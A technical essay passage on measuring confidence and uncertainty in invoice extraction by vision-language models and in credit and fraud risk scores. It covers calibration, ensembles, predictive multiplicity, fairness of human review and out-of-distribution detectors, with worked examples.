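Confidence scores may not reveal when a model has invented text. In the darkest of Ferdous's photographs, the first model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. The AUROC of the token probability dropped to 0.62, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the level of chance. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model, since no threshold on the model's own score would have caught the problem.

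### Adding evidence from the page

Kumar's system reads each invoice twice with GPT-4o, using two prompts. The first names a field to extract, so the model tends to supply a value even when the field is missing. The second calls for the values that stand out on the page, so the model tends to overlook small print. If the first prompt yields a due date and the second doesn't, the date may be invented, which repeating one prompt five times would not expose.

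The system uses boosted trees to combine the two readings with token probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness and position, 40 measurements in all. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They learn from fields someone has already marked right or wrong. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.928, against 0.705 for the average log-probability.

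Much of that gain came from the training. Trees that used only the token statistics and the field type reached an AUROC of 0.880, and trees that used everything except the second reading reached 0.911. The test set had only 267 fields, of which about 71 were wrong, so chance could shift an AUROC of 0.928 by about 0.03 either way. The gain over 0.705 is too large to be due to chance. The 0.017 gain from the second reading might be due to chance, although the area under the risk–coverage curve also improved, from 0.065 to 0.043.

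Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which cannot be right as stated. 80% of the 267 fields is about 214, and the model extracted only about 196 fields correctly, so even a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of about 92%.

Jin and colleagues also use boosted trees to combine their evidence on legibility, layout and validation. The 34 measurements include the sharpness, contrast and height of the print, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and how much the model's value differs from the OCR text at the same spot. The legibility measurements also include the model's stated confidence, and the validation measurements include agreement with a second model.

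In one example, Gemini was asked for the issue date of a broadcasting order and returned the date the page was printed, which was in the footer. The text was perfectly clear, and Gemini gave a confidence of 0.995. The combined score for that date was 0.083, because issue dates rarely appear in footers. The correct date, which Qwen had found, scored 0.943.

Layout accounted for 49% of the influence on the combined score and legibility for 39%. The validation rules added little because the wrong values were usually well formed and the documents had no identifiers with checksums. Agreement with the second model was the useful part of the group that included these rules.

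### Good ranking and good calibration

A firm that wants to apply the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, and a high AUROC does not guarantee them. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Lonkar gives the formula: sort the fields into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of fields:

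$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of fields. Suppose 200 fields have a confidence of 0.95 and 85% of them are right, while 100 fields have a confidence of 0.60 and 60% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error is about 0.067.

Kumar's combined score ranked fields well but had a calibration error of 0.199, so its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Kumar then applied isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to replace each score with the share of fields that were correct at about that score. The method never reverses the order of two fields. It cut the calibration error to 0.034 and barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.928 to 0.926.

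A score can also be well calibrated but rank fields poorly. If 73% of fields are right and the software gives every field a confidence of 0.73, the calibration error is zero, but the score is useless for choosing which fields to review. Recalibration cannot fix this, because every field would still have the same score. Agreement across five readings was a milder case in Kumar's test, with a calibration error of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.744.

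Even a calibration error of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points, is large beside the 98.5% threshold in the invoice example, which leaves a margin of only 1.5 points. A firm would therefore have to check calibration near the threshold. Lonkar also warns that the overall figure depends on the choice of bins and can hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Kumar found such a subgroup in free text, which was overconfident at high scores, although numeric fields were well calibrated.

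### How many fields could skip review

Jin and colleagues calculated what share of fields a firm could accept while keeping the error rate among them below a target. They set the threshold on labelled examples using Learn-Then-Test, a statistical procedure that limits the chance of exceeding the target error rate. The tests covered real invoices (the DocILE dataset), synthetic invoices (FATURA) and forms for ordering advertising (VRDU). In the columns with two figures, Qwen comes before Gemini.

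| Documents | Measure | Stated confidence | Combined score | Combined score, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | AUROC | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.915 |
| | Coverage at 5% error | 0.3% / 0.1% | 20.7% / 21.4% | 28.1% |
| | Coverage at 10% error | 1.6% / 0.1% | 39.3% / 42.6% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | AUROC | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.997 |
| | Coverage at 5% error | 0.1% / 1.4% | 62.4% / 66.6% | 68.4% |
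| | Coverage at 10% error | 0.1% / 7.0% | 66.3% / 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Advertising forms | AUROC | 0.597 / 0.550 | 0.921 / 0.934 | 0.928 |
| | Coverage at 5% error | 1.5% / 0.1% | 25.7% / 35.9% | 41.3% |
| | Coverage at 10% error | 2.9% / 0.1% | 60.5% / 66.9% | 70.8% |

They report that AUROC rose from 0.54–0.74, a range that includes agreement across readings, to 0.90–0.99. The combined score allowed a good deal of automation, while the models' own scores allowed almost none. The last column is higher because the system uses the second model to correct the first, keeping the value with the higher combined score where they disagree.

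The readings behind these figures were surprisingly poor. Only 52% to 54% of the values from real invoices were correct, and 60% to 64% of those from the other two sets. Strict matching rules may explain part of this. For example, the letters and digits in names and addresses had to match exactly.

The share of correct values also limits coverage. If 63.9% of fields are correct and up to 5% of accepted fields may be wrong, coverage cannot exceed 67.3% ($63.9/0.95$), whatever confidence score is used. On synthetic invoices, the combined score for Gemini reached 66.6% coverage, so a better score could add almost nothing, and the firm would need more accurate readings to raise coverage further. On real invoices, the limit was about 57% and coverage was 21%, which leaves plenty of room for a better score to raise it.

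A 5% error target is loose for payments. Suppose the firm with 50,000 invoice fields a day reaches 28.1% coverage, the best result for real invoices, with an error rate of exactly 5%. It accepts 14,050 fields, of which about 700 are wrong. At €40 each, those errors cost about €28,000, while having a reviewer check all 14,050 fields would cost €8,430. On these assumptions, the firm should not automate any of them at that target. Jin and colleagues do not report coverage for a stricter one.

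### Checking a value against its source

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) gives each field two scores, one for whether the value is right and one for whether the software has found its place on the page. The value can be right when the location is wrong. If an invoice has a single line item, the same amount may appear beside the item and at the bottom, and software may return the correct total but point to the amount beside the item.

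The system does not change the firm's existing extraction model. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and the extracted values and marks a box for each value. A separate neural network then estimates the probability that each value is correct and the probability that its location is correct. Because Qwen3-VL-4B is open, this network can use its internal activations as well as its token probabilities. Adding the activations raised the AUROC from 0.730 to 0.914 for values and from 0.681 to 0.906 for locations, using the small model as supplied.

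The ranking figures can mislead badly, though. On one unfamiliar type of form, the untuned model placed only 1.9% of its boxes correctly. Its location score still had an AUROC of 0.980 and a calibration error of 0.006, because it correctly gave nearly every box a low score. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted about 1% of fields. Harikrishnan and colleagues therefore always report accuracy and coverage together. After they trained the model to locate values, the full system accepted 52% of values on familiar documents at a threshold of 0.80, and 92.7% of those were right.

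Jha uses a different method that needs no labelled examples. After extracting a table, the software rebuilds it from the extracted data and compares the result with the original image. For ordinary text, it reads the same region again with OCR and counts the differences. The software always checks against the original page because a table rebuilt accurately from wrong data would still match that data.

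On 500 tables, the rank correlation between this score and extraction accuracy was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. The test left out the visual comparison, so it mostly compared two readings of each table. On 100 scanned forms, the correlation was 0.61. Jha's highest figure, 0.88 for text from digital PDFs, means little because the score and the accuracy were both measured against the text embedded in the PDF, so they were bound to agree.

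The check fails when both readings contain the same mistake, as Jha acknowledges. It can also reject a correct reading if the second one misreads faint print. Because it tests only whether the text matches a region of the page, it can accept a value from a field other than the one the firm asked for. VERDICT's value score could in principle catch that error, but Harikrishnan and colleagues trained it on some 75,000 labelled fields.

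### Unfamiliar layouts

Jin and colleagues measure how familiar a page looks by laying a grid of 32 by 32 cells over it and marking every cell that contains text. This gives a rough fingerprint of the layout, whatever the words say. The system finds the 50 most similar fingerprints among earlier documents and gives each a weight $w_i$ for its similarity. Familiarity then has two measures, the highest weight and an effective number of neighbours,

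$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Ten neighbours count as ten if their weights are equal, but as about 3.3 if one has a weight of 1 and the other nine have weights of 0.1 each.

The neighbours also show where each field should be. The system measures how far a value is from the nearest label-like word, in multiples of that word's height so that page scale does not matter. It starts with the field's typical position across all documents and adjusts this towards its position in the similar ones. For a familiar template, the expected area is small, and a value outside it gets a low score. A new template has few similar documents to guide the adjustment, so the expected area stays wide and position is weak evidence of whether the value is right.

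Whether a field from a new template goes to a reviewer then depends on the other evidence. Having few effective neighbours lowers the field's combined score, and Jin and colleagues expect most such fields to be reviewed. The document then joins the index, and the template becomes familiar after a few more like it. Jin and colleagues consider new templates rare at a bank, where the same forms recur, but a firm that often takes on new suppliers would see more of them. The argument is plausible, but the paper has no separate results for new templates.

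A redesign that looks like the old layout may be harder to catch. For example, a supplier might put last month's balance where the total used to be. The fingerprint ignores words, and the system picks the nearby label by position without checking what it says, so the page would look familiar and the system would read the balance as the total. Only the other evidence, such as arithmetic or a second model that reads the label correctly, could reveal the error.

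Good results on familiar documents are a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones. The model that gave 400 cheques the same date had an F1 score of 0.983 on cheques like those in its training, but 0.593 on the Indian cheques. The F1 score combines missed and wrong values into one figure. Another model that Patel and colleagues trained scored lower on the familiar cheques, at 0.906, but higher on the Indian ones, at 0.788.

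Confidence scores also become less reliable on unfamiliar documents. Harikrishnan and colleagues tested their full system on two kinds of document it had not trained on. The AUROC for values fell from 0.940 to 0.611 on shareholding notices and 0.783 on filings by foreign agents. The numbers inside the model still contained information about which fields were correct, but the patterns that had identified correct fields in the training documents no longer worked. Without labels from the new forms, the location score was more accurate when the system ignored those numbers and relied on token probabilities and agreement with OCR.

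About 120 labelled fields from each new form reversed much of the drop in the location score, which rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the filings. The value score, which matters more to a firm about to pay an invoice, rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the filings. Only about 14% of the values in the filings were wrong, so 120 labels would have included about 17 errors to learn from, which may be too few.

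## Measuring uncertainty in a risk score

A reviewer can settle a doubtful invoice total by looking at the page, but nobody can look up whether a loan applicant will default. A firm can still assess how well supported a risk score is, though not from the score alone. A fraud score of 50% can be a very precise estimate if it is based on 20,000 similar payments, while a score of 2% may be based on almost no data.

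### Unpredictable outcomes and missing knowledge

Suppose a lender has made 2,000 loans to people much like a new applicant, and 200 of them defaulted. The estimated default rate of 10% is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The model still cannot predict whether this applicant will default, because that may depend on an illness or a lost job that the available data don't predict. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and records of more past loans would not reduce it.

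The second applicant runs a kind of business to which the lender has made only 50 loans, one of which defaulted. The lender therefore estimates a default rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and shrinks as the lender sees more cases.

Real data rarely show how much of each kind of uncertainty is present. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) therefore uses test cases with exact probabilities. In one, a healthcare company in a recession has strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, and its probability of default is 12.3%. A perfect model would give that figure but still couldn't predict with certainty whether the company will default. Nobody knows the true probability for a real borrower, so a lender cannot tell how much of its model's error a better model would remove.

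Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on which facts the lender has collected. A bank statement that shows missed rent might raise the first applicant's estimated risk from 10% to 30%. Without new facts, a reviewer can add little to that applicant's assessment. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a person who decides a credit application unaided cannot foresee the future any better than the model can. For the second applicant, however, a reviewer who knows the trade could help even without new documents.

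Selective labels can make a risk score too low even when the model was trained on thousands of cases, because the lender only observes repayment by the applicants it accepts. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that staff may reject people for reasons missing from the model's data, such as a court judgment. Suppose 100 applicants have identical data in the model, but 20 of them have a judgment against them. Reviewers reject those 20, who would have defaulted 30% of the time, and accept the other 80, who default 2% of the time. The model is trained only on the 80, so it predicts a 2% default rate for all such applicants. If the lender then approves them all automatically, 7.6% will default.

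Testing the model on accepted applicants would not expose this error. Kozodoi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rare sample of small loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants improved the models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and raised profit by about 8% when they used the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept.

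### Recalibrating scores when fraud is rare

Fraud models often learn from a data set with most of the genuine payments removed, because frauds are so rare. This inflates the scores. If the training set keeps every fraud but only a fraction $\beta$ of the genuine payments, the odds of fraud in it are $1/\beta$ times too high. A raw score $s$ then corresponds to a probability of

$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}.$$

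Suppose a firm keeps only 1% of its genuine payments in its training data. A raw score of 50% then means a fraud probability of about 1%, and a raw score of 90% means about 8.3%. With the payment costs used earlier and a fallible reviewer, a firm that treated the 50% score as the fraud probability would block the payment. At the true probability of about 1%, approving the payment has an expected cost of about €5, and blocking it about €25.

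The formula corrects only for the missing genuine payments. A firm can correct other errors by fitting the scores to known outcomes with isotonic regression, as Kumar did for invoices. Reviewers help by establishing those outcomes, provided they check some randomly chosen payments as well as suspicious ones.

This is slow when the events are rare. Among 500 payments with a true fraud probability of 2%, there will usually be between 4 and 16 frauds, an observed rate of 0.8% to 3.2%. The lower edge of the fallible reviewer's band was 1.6%, so 500 payments are too few to show whether these payments belong above or below it.

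Recalibration also matches scores only to average default rates. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score of 3%, and 30 of them default. The score looks perfectly calibrated, but 900 of the applicants may have a default rate of 2% and the other 100 a rate of 12%. Sargeant and colleagues warn that lenders seldom check calibration even for all applicants together, let alone within demographic groups.

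### Spread across an ensemble

A firm can look for epistemic uncertainty by training several models and comparing their scores for the same person. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) did this with boosted trees, which Jin and colleagues also used to combine evidence about invoice fields. They trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds, so each model's trees learned from different random subsets of the cases.

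They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If $M$ models give the scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The remainder is zero when all the models give the same score, and grows as their scores move apart. Here are the results for two loan applicants whom five models have scored:

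| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 5, 5, 6, 5% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 15% |
| Average | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Total uncertainty | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0.0006 bits | 0.033 bits |

The two applicants have the same average score and the same total uncertainty, but the epistemic part is about 50 times as large for applicant B. A threshold on total entropy would treat them alike. It would also send every score near 50% to a reviewer, even when the score is well founded.

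The difference matters when the lender applies the cost rule. Suppose the lender earns €100 if the loan is repaid and loses €900 if it is not, so lending is profitable when the probability of default is below 10%. At 5%, either loan has an expected profit of €50. Now suppose that one of the five models is right about each applicant, each with equal probability, and that a reviewer can find out which. For applicant A, the review is worth nothing, because all five scores are below 10% and the lender would make the loan whichever model was right. For applicant B, the lender would refuse the loan if the true probability were 15%. This raises the expected profit to €60, so the review is worth up to €10.

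At €36 an hour, €10 pays for about 17 minutes of a reviewer's time. The reviewer might discover that the applicant entered a monthly income as an annual one, and that only one of the models relied heavily on income. New evidence about future repayment, such as a bank statement, could be valuable for either applicant, but that would be a reason to collect more information regardless of model uncertainty.

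Spread among the models, the epistemic part of uncertainty, is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. Malinin and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked errors, from 0 for a random order to 100 for a perfect one. On a census data set for predicting income, total uncertainty scored 72 and the epistemic part 49. Total uncertainty also did better on the other seven classification tasks. The ensemble was barely better than a single model at ranking errors. Most errors presumably came from unpredictable outcomes, on which the models agreed.

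The epistemic part detected unfamiliar inputs much better than total uncertainty did, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.52 on the census data. But the test was fairly easy, because the unfamiliar cases came from an unrelated data set and had their categories filled in at random. Boosted trees also handle extreme values poorly. If the largest loan in training was €50,000, every tree will treat an application for €500,000 much like one for €50,000, so all ten models may give similar scores that the training data doesn't support. Methods that measure how far a case lies from the training data address this directly.

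Training ten models takes ten times as long as training one. Malinin and colleagues also built a version that trains faster, using a single model of 1,000 trees and recording its prediction at ten points as the trees accumulated. These ten predictions are closely related, and the faster version usually detected unfamiliar inputs less well.

The benefit of setting aside cases on which models disagree can also depend on the outcome being predicted. In *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem*, Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict disease from health checks in one Japanese region and tested them in another. When they set aside the people on whom the networks disagreed most, the AUROC improved for hypertension but not for diabetes.

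### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Many models can be about equally accurate overall but lead to different decisions in individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, two models put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, although neither model was more lenient overall. For many of those applicants, the two placements were one tenth apart, but for some they were three or more tenths apart.

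Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure for each person, the conflict ratio. A firm trains many models, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best, and counts their decisions. If $n_1$ models would refuse an applicant and $n_0$ would accept, the ratio is

$$c = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}.$$

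The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. With a cut-off of 10%, applicant A has a ratio of 0 and applicant B a ratio of 0.2. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that suppliers of high-risk AI systems give their customers a tool for calculating the ratio, so that a lender could see when a decision depends on which model it bought.

The way a firm varies its models strongly affects how much conflict it finds between them. In a test on artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, changing only settings such as tree depth. These trees missed much of the conflict. A set of 200 trees, each trained on 800 cases drawn at random from the same data, found most of it.

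The test also shows a weakness of the measure. The conflict was in a region where labels were random and evenly split, so its cause was aleatoric, and training every tree on entirely new data revealed more conflict. Similarly, if five models give an applicant 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2%, the conflict ratio is 0.4, twice that of applicant B, although the models agree almost perfectly. A reviewer may add little to such a case. For fraud, a firm would also need a better test than accuracy of which models are equally good, since a model that approves every payment is 99.8% accurate if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent.

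*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses the models' scores instead of counting their decisions. Its method sends a case to a reviewer if the average score is close to the cut-off or if small changes to the input move the individual models' scores. Compared with checking a single model, this left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed and moderately increased the number of reviews. The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right.

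As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, models can agree and all be wrong. For example, every model trained on the loans that reviewers had already screened for court judgments would estimate the default rate at about 2%. Disagreement may also be less common than the number of possible models suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the problem depends on how far the models' predictions overlap and may be much milder than a worst-case analysis implies.

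Some disagreements between models can be resolved without a human reviewer. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines an algorithm that adjusts two conflicting models until they nearly agree, in theory without making either less accurate. If one model gives a group of borrowers a 4% risk and another gives them 12%, the lender can use past outcomes for the group to see which is closer. But a lender that has always rejected such people has no outcomes to check the models against.

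### People with short credit files

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studied a widely used American credit score with data on 50 million people. It included rejected mortgage applicants by checking whether they later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

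A better model would not have closed the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, but neither using a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller group more weight made any real difference. Differences in applicants' files, including file length and past defaults, accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap.

The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would reduce, is ambiguous for a borrower with a short credit file, because records of another million such borrowers would hardly help but another five years of this borrower's history would. Given the current file, the uncertainty is largely aleatoric, so the models in an ensemble may produce very similar scores even when those scores are poor evidence about the person. A lender that relies on the spread of scores to find doubtful cases could miss many of these applicants.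 It would do better to treat a short file as a separate reason for review and have the reviewer ask for other evidence, such as rent payments.

In a simulation using Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups removed up to half of the difference in approval rates between them. The simulation assumes that somebody can supply the missing information.

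### Who waits for a review

Groups with noisier scores may well face more human reviews. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) argues that historically disadvantaged groups have fewer records in lending data and therefore less certain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that such applicants would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got, and that this could count as a disadvantage under British equality law. They study a hypothetical lender, however, and do not measure any delays.

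A lender can measure its review rate for each group of applicants. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) makes a similar measurement for software that predicts how pupils will answer mathematics questions. When the software withheld 20% of its predictions overall, it withheld 19% to 22% for every gender group, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions and does not consider it unfair. A lender could defend a higher review rate for applicants with short credit files in the same way, but those applicants would still have to wait for a review.

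Suppose a review takes five days, and the lender reviews 10% of applicants with long credit files and 30% of those with short ones. The average delay is half a day for applicants with long files and a day and a half for those with short ones, but everyone reviewed waits the full five days and may lose a house or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. An applicant the model would have approved is worse off for the wait, while one it would have refused may benefit, because the reviewer might approve the loan.

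For that reason, too few reviews can also harm a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that decide only the cases where their confidence is highest. When a model skipped half the cases in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the rest rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model skipped more cases, because its confidence was highest where it was wrong.

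None of the five data sets concerns credit, but the same cause could arise in credit scoring. If a model has learned that frequent movers tend to default, it may with high confidence classify a reliable tenant who has moved for work as a bad risk, and the application will be refused without review. The accuracy figures also exclude the skipped cases, so they do not show whether good reviewers would narrow the gap overall.

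Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by first training models to be about equally accurate for every group. This method requires group labels during training, and American law forbids lenders from using protected-group membership to build credit models. Blattner and Nelson's results also suggest that retraining would help little where credit files are short.

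## Detecting applicants and transactions unlike the training data

A lender can count the accounts on each credit file and send every file with only a few to a reviewer. Other applicants differ from the training data in ways that no rule covers, and the risk score may not reflect this.

A tree model treats extreme values much like the largest values in its training data. Suppose the highest income in that data is €200,000, and an applicant enters €2 million. Each tree tests whether income is above certain cut-offs, and the training procedure places every cut-off between two incomes in the data, so none lies above €200,000. If the applicant's other details match those of the highest earner, both get the same score, perhaps a 1.5% chance of default. But the applicant may have entered the income in Hungarian forints, in which case it is only about €5,000.

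*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (2021) lists this inability to extrapolate as one of two significant problems with tree models. Outside the range of the training data, a random forest, which averages many trees, also predicts values close to those of the nearest training cases, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains. Logistic regression would not help here either, because it would extend the trend and give the applicant an even lower risk.

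Tree models sometimes give uncertain scores for unfamiliar cases. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests that such cases can land in leaves, the end points of a tree, where the training outcomes were mixed. The score then looks uncertain because the outcomes were mixed, not because the case is unfamiliar. If nearly all the high earners in the training data repaid, the €2 million applicant's score would still look confident. The lender therefore needs a separate detector that compares each applicant with the training data.

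### Measuring distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case $x$ is from the average $\mu$ of the training data, and allows for the way the features vary together:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is related. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

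$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the features are income and monthly spending, with a correlation of 0.8. One applicant is two standard deviations above average on both, at (2, 2), and has a squared distance of $(4 - 6.4 + 4)/0.36$, or about 4.4. Another has the same income but spending two standard deviations below average, at (2, −2), and has a squared distance of $(4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40$. If the data follow a bell curve, 99% of applicants have a squared distance below 9.2, so the detector flags only the second applicant. Checking each feature separately would treat the two applicants alike, because every value is two standard deviations from its average.

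The lender cannot tell from the flag whether the second applicant exaggerated their income or is merely frugal. By design, the cut-off also flags 1% of ordinary applicants. Real incomes don't follow a bell curve, so a lender would do better to take their logarithms first, or to set the cut-off using the distances of ordinary applicants left out of the calculation.

The Mahalanobis distance works badly when the training data form separate clusters. Suppose half of a firm's payments are about €10 and the other half about €1,000. A payment of €505 is exactly average, so its distance is zero, although the firm has never seen a payment like it. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by averaging the distances to the $k$ closest training cases $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$:

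$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(j)} \rVert.$$

The €505 payment is about €495 from its nearest neighbours, so it gets a high score. If the firm uses more than one feature, it has to standardise them first, or a difference of a few hundred euros will outweigh a difference of twenty years in age.

A fixed cut-off on this score is too strict where the training data are sparse. For example, incomes often differ by €500,000 between two millionaires but seldom between two people on ordinary salaries. The local outlier factor adjusts for this by comparing the density of training cases around $x$ with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value of 5 means that training cases are about five times as sparse around $x$ as around its neighbours.

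An isolation forest uses trees, but ignores the outcomes. Each tree starts from a random sample of $n$ training cases, picks a feature and a cut-off within its range at random, and repeats this until every case is alone. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after few cuts. If a case needs $h(x)$ cuts on average, its score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{i} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

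where $c(n)$ is the number of cuts that a typical case would need. With samples of 256 cases, this is about 10.2. A case that is alone after 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 cuts scores 0.44. Because every cut-off lies within the range of the data, though, an income of €2 million gets exactly the same score as €200,000 if the other details match. That score may be high enough for a flag, since the highest earner also stands apart, but it does not show how much further out the €2 million applicant is.

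Another type of detector compresses each case into fewer numbers, rebuilds it, and measures the reconstruction error. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of a case with $m$ features, the error is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{m} (x_l - \hat{x}_l)^2.$$

The error is small when the case follows the patterns in the training data. For income and spending, the best way to keep a single number is to keep their average. The applicant at (2, 2) has an average of 2 and comes back unchanged. The applicant at (2, −2) has an average of 0 and comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 8. The third row of this table shows what can go wrong:

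| Applicant | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.4 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 40 | 8 |
| (20, 20) | 444 | 0 |

An applicant whose income and spending are both extremely high fits the pattern, so this detector misses the case. Autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress and rebuild their input, can learn curved patterns and may not fail in exactly this way. A firm should still test them on extreme values.

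### Scores taken from the classifier itself

Many detectors avoid building a second model and use the output of the classifier that makes the prediction. The simplest measure of unfamiliarity is one minus the probability of the most likely class:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

If the model gives a 2% chance of default, $u$ is 0.02. The energy score uses the classifier's raw outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$, before it turns them into probabilities:

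$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

With $T = 1$, raw outputs of 4 and 0 give the top class a probability of 98.2%, and so do outputs of 14 and 10. The two pairs have energies of about −4 and −14, so the energy score can distinguish cases with the same probabilities. The method assumes that familiar cases have lower energy.

Both scores can fail badly because a neural network often becomes more confident as a case moves away from the training data. Suppose the network's log-odds of default grow in proportion to the inputs and are −2 for an ordinary applicant, which is a 12% predicted chance of default. For an applicant whose inputs are all ten times as large, the log-odds are −20 and the predicted chance is about two in a billion.

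Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, showed this with records from intensive care. They trained networks to predict which patients would die in hospital, then multiplied one measurement per patient by 10, 100 or 1,000 and checked whether 24 detectors noticed. Here, the AUROC compares altered records with unaltered ones. These are some results from the larger of two databases:

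| Detector | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a plain neural network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

The plain network's confidence was worse than guessing at detecting errors, and got worse as the error grew. A transformer, a network that weighs the features against one another, did not have this problem but barely detected a tenfold error. The local outlier factor did far better at every error size. A network can still be useful if the detector uses its internal activations instead of its confidence. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the activations of a deeper network, the AUROC was 0.744 for a tenfold error and 0.913 for a thousandfold one.

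### Cases just outside the data

A misplaced decimal point is fairly easy to detect, since the altered value is often far outside the normal range. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained detectors on one hospital database and tested them on another. An autoencoder reached AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.998, depending on which database was used for training. But when they trained it on patients over 70 and treated younger patients as unfamiliar, its AUROCs were only 0.500 and 0.568, and no other detector did much better.

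The poor results for younger patients may be due to the data rather than the detectors. Many 60-year-olds have the same heart rate and blood values as 75-year-olds, so their records may be indistinguishable. Outcomes may still differ between people with matching records. A lender that trained its model on older borrowers may find that a 25-year-old with the same income and debts defaults more often, and a detector that uses only income and debts cannot flag such applicants.

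Selective labels produce many such cases. Public loan data usually cover only approved applicants, so *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (2022) imitated a lender's decisions with a neural network, trained a second model on the applicants the network accepted, and checked whether a detector could recognise those it rejected. Some of the rejected applicants were very close to the edge of the accepted group, as one would expect when a lender applies a cutoff to a continuous range of applicants.

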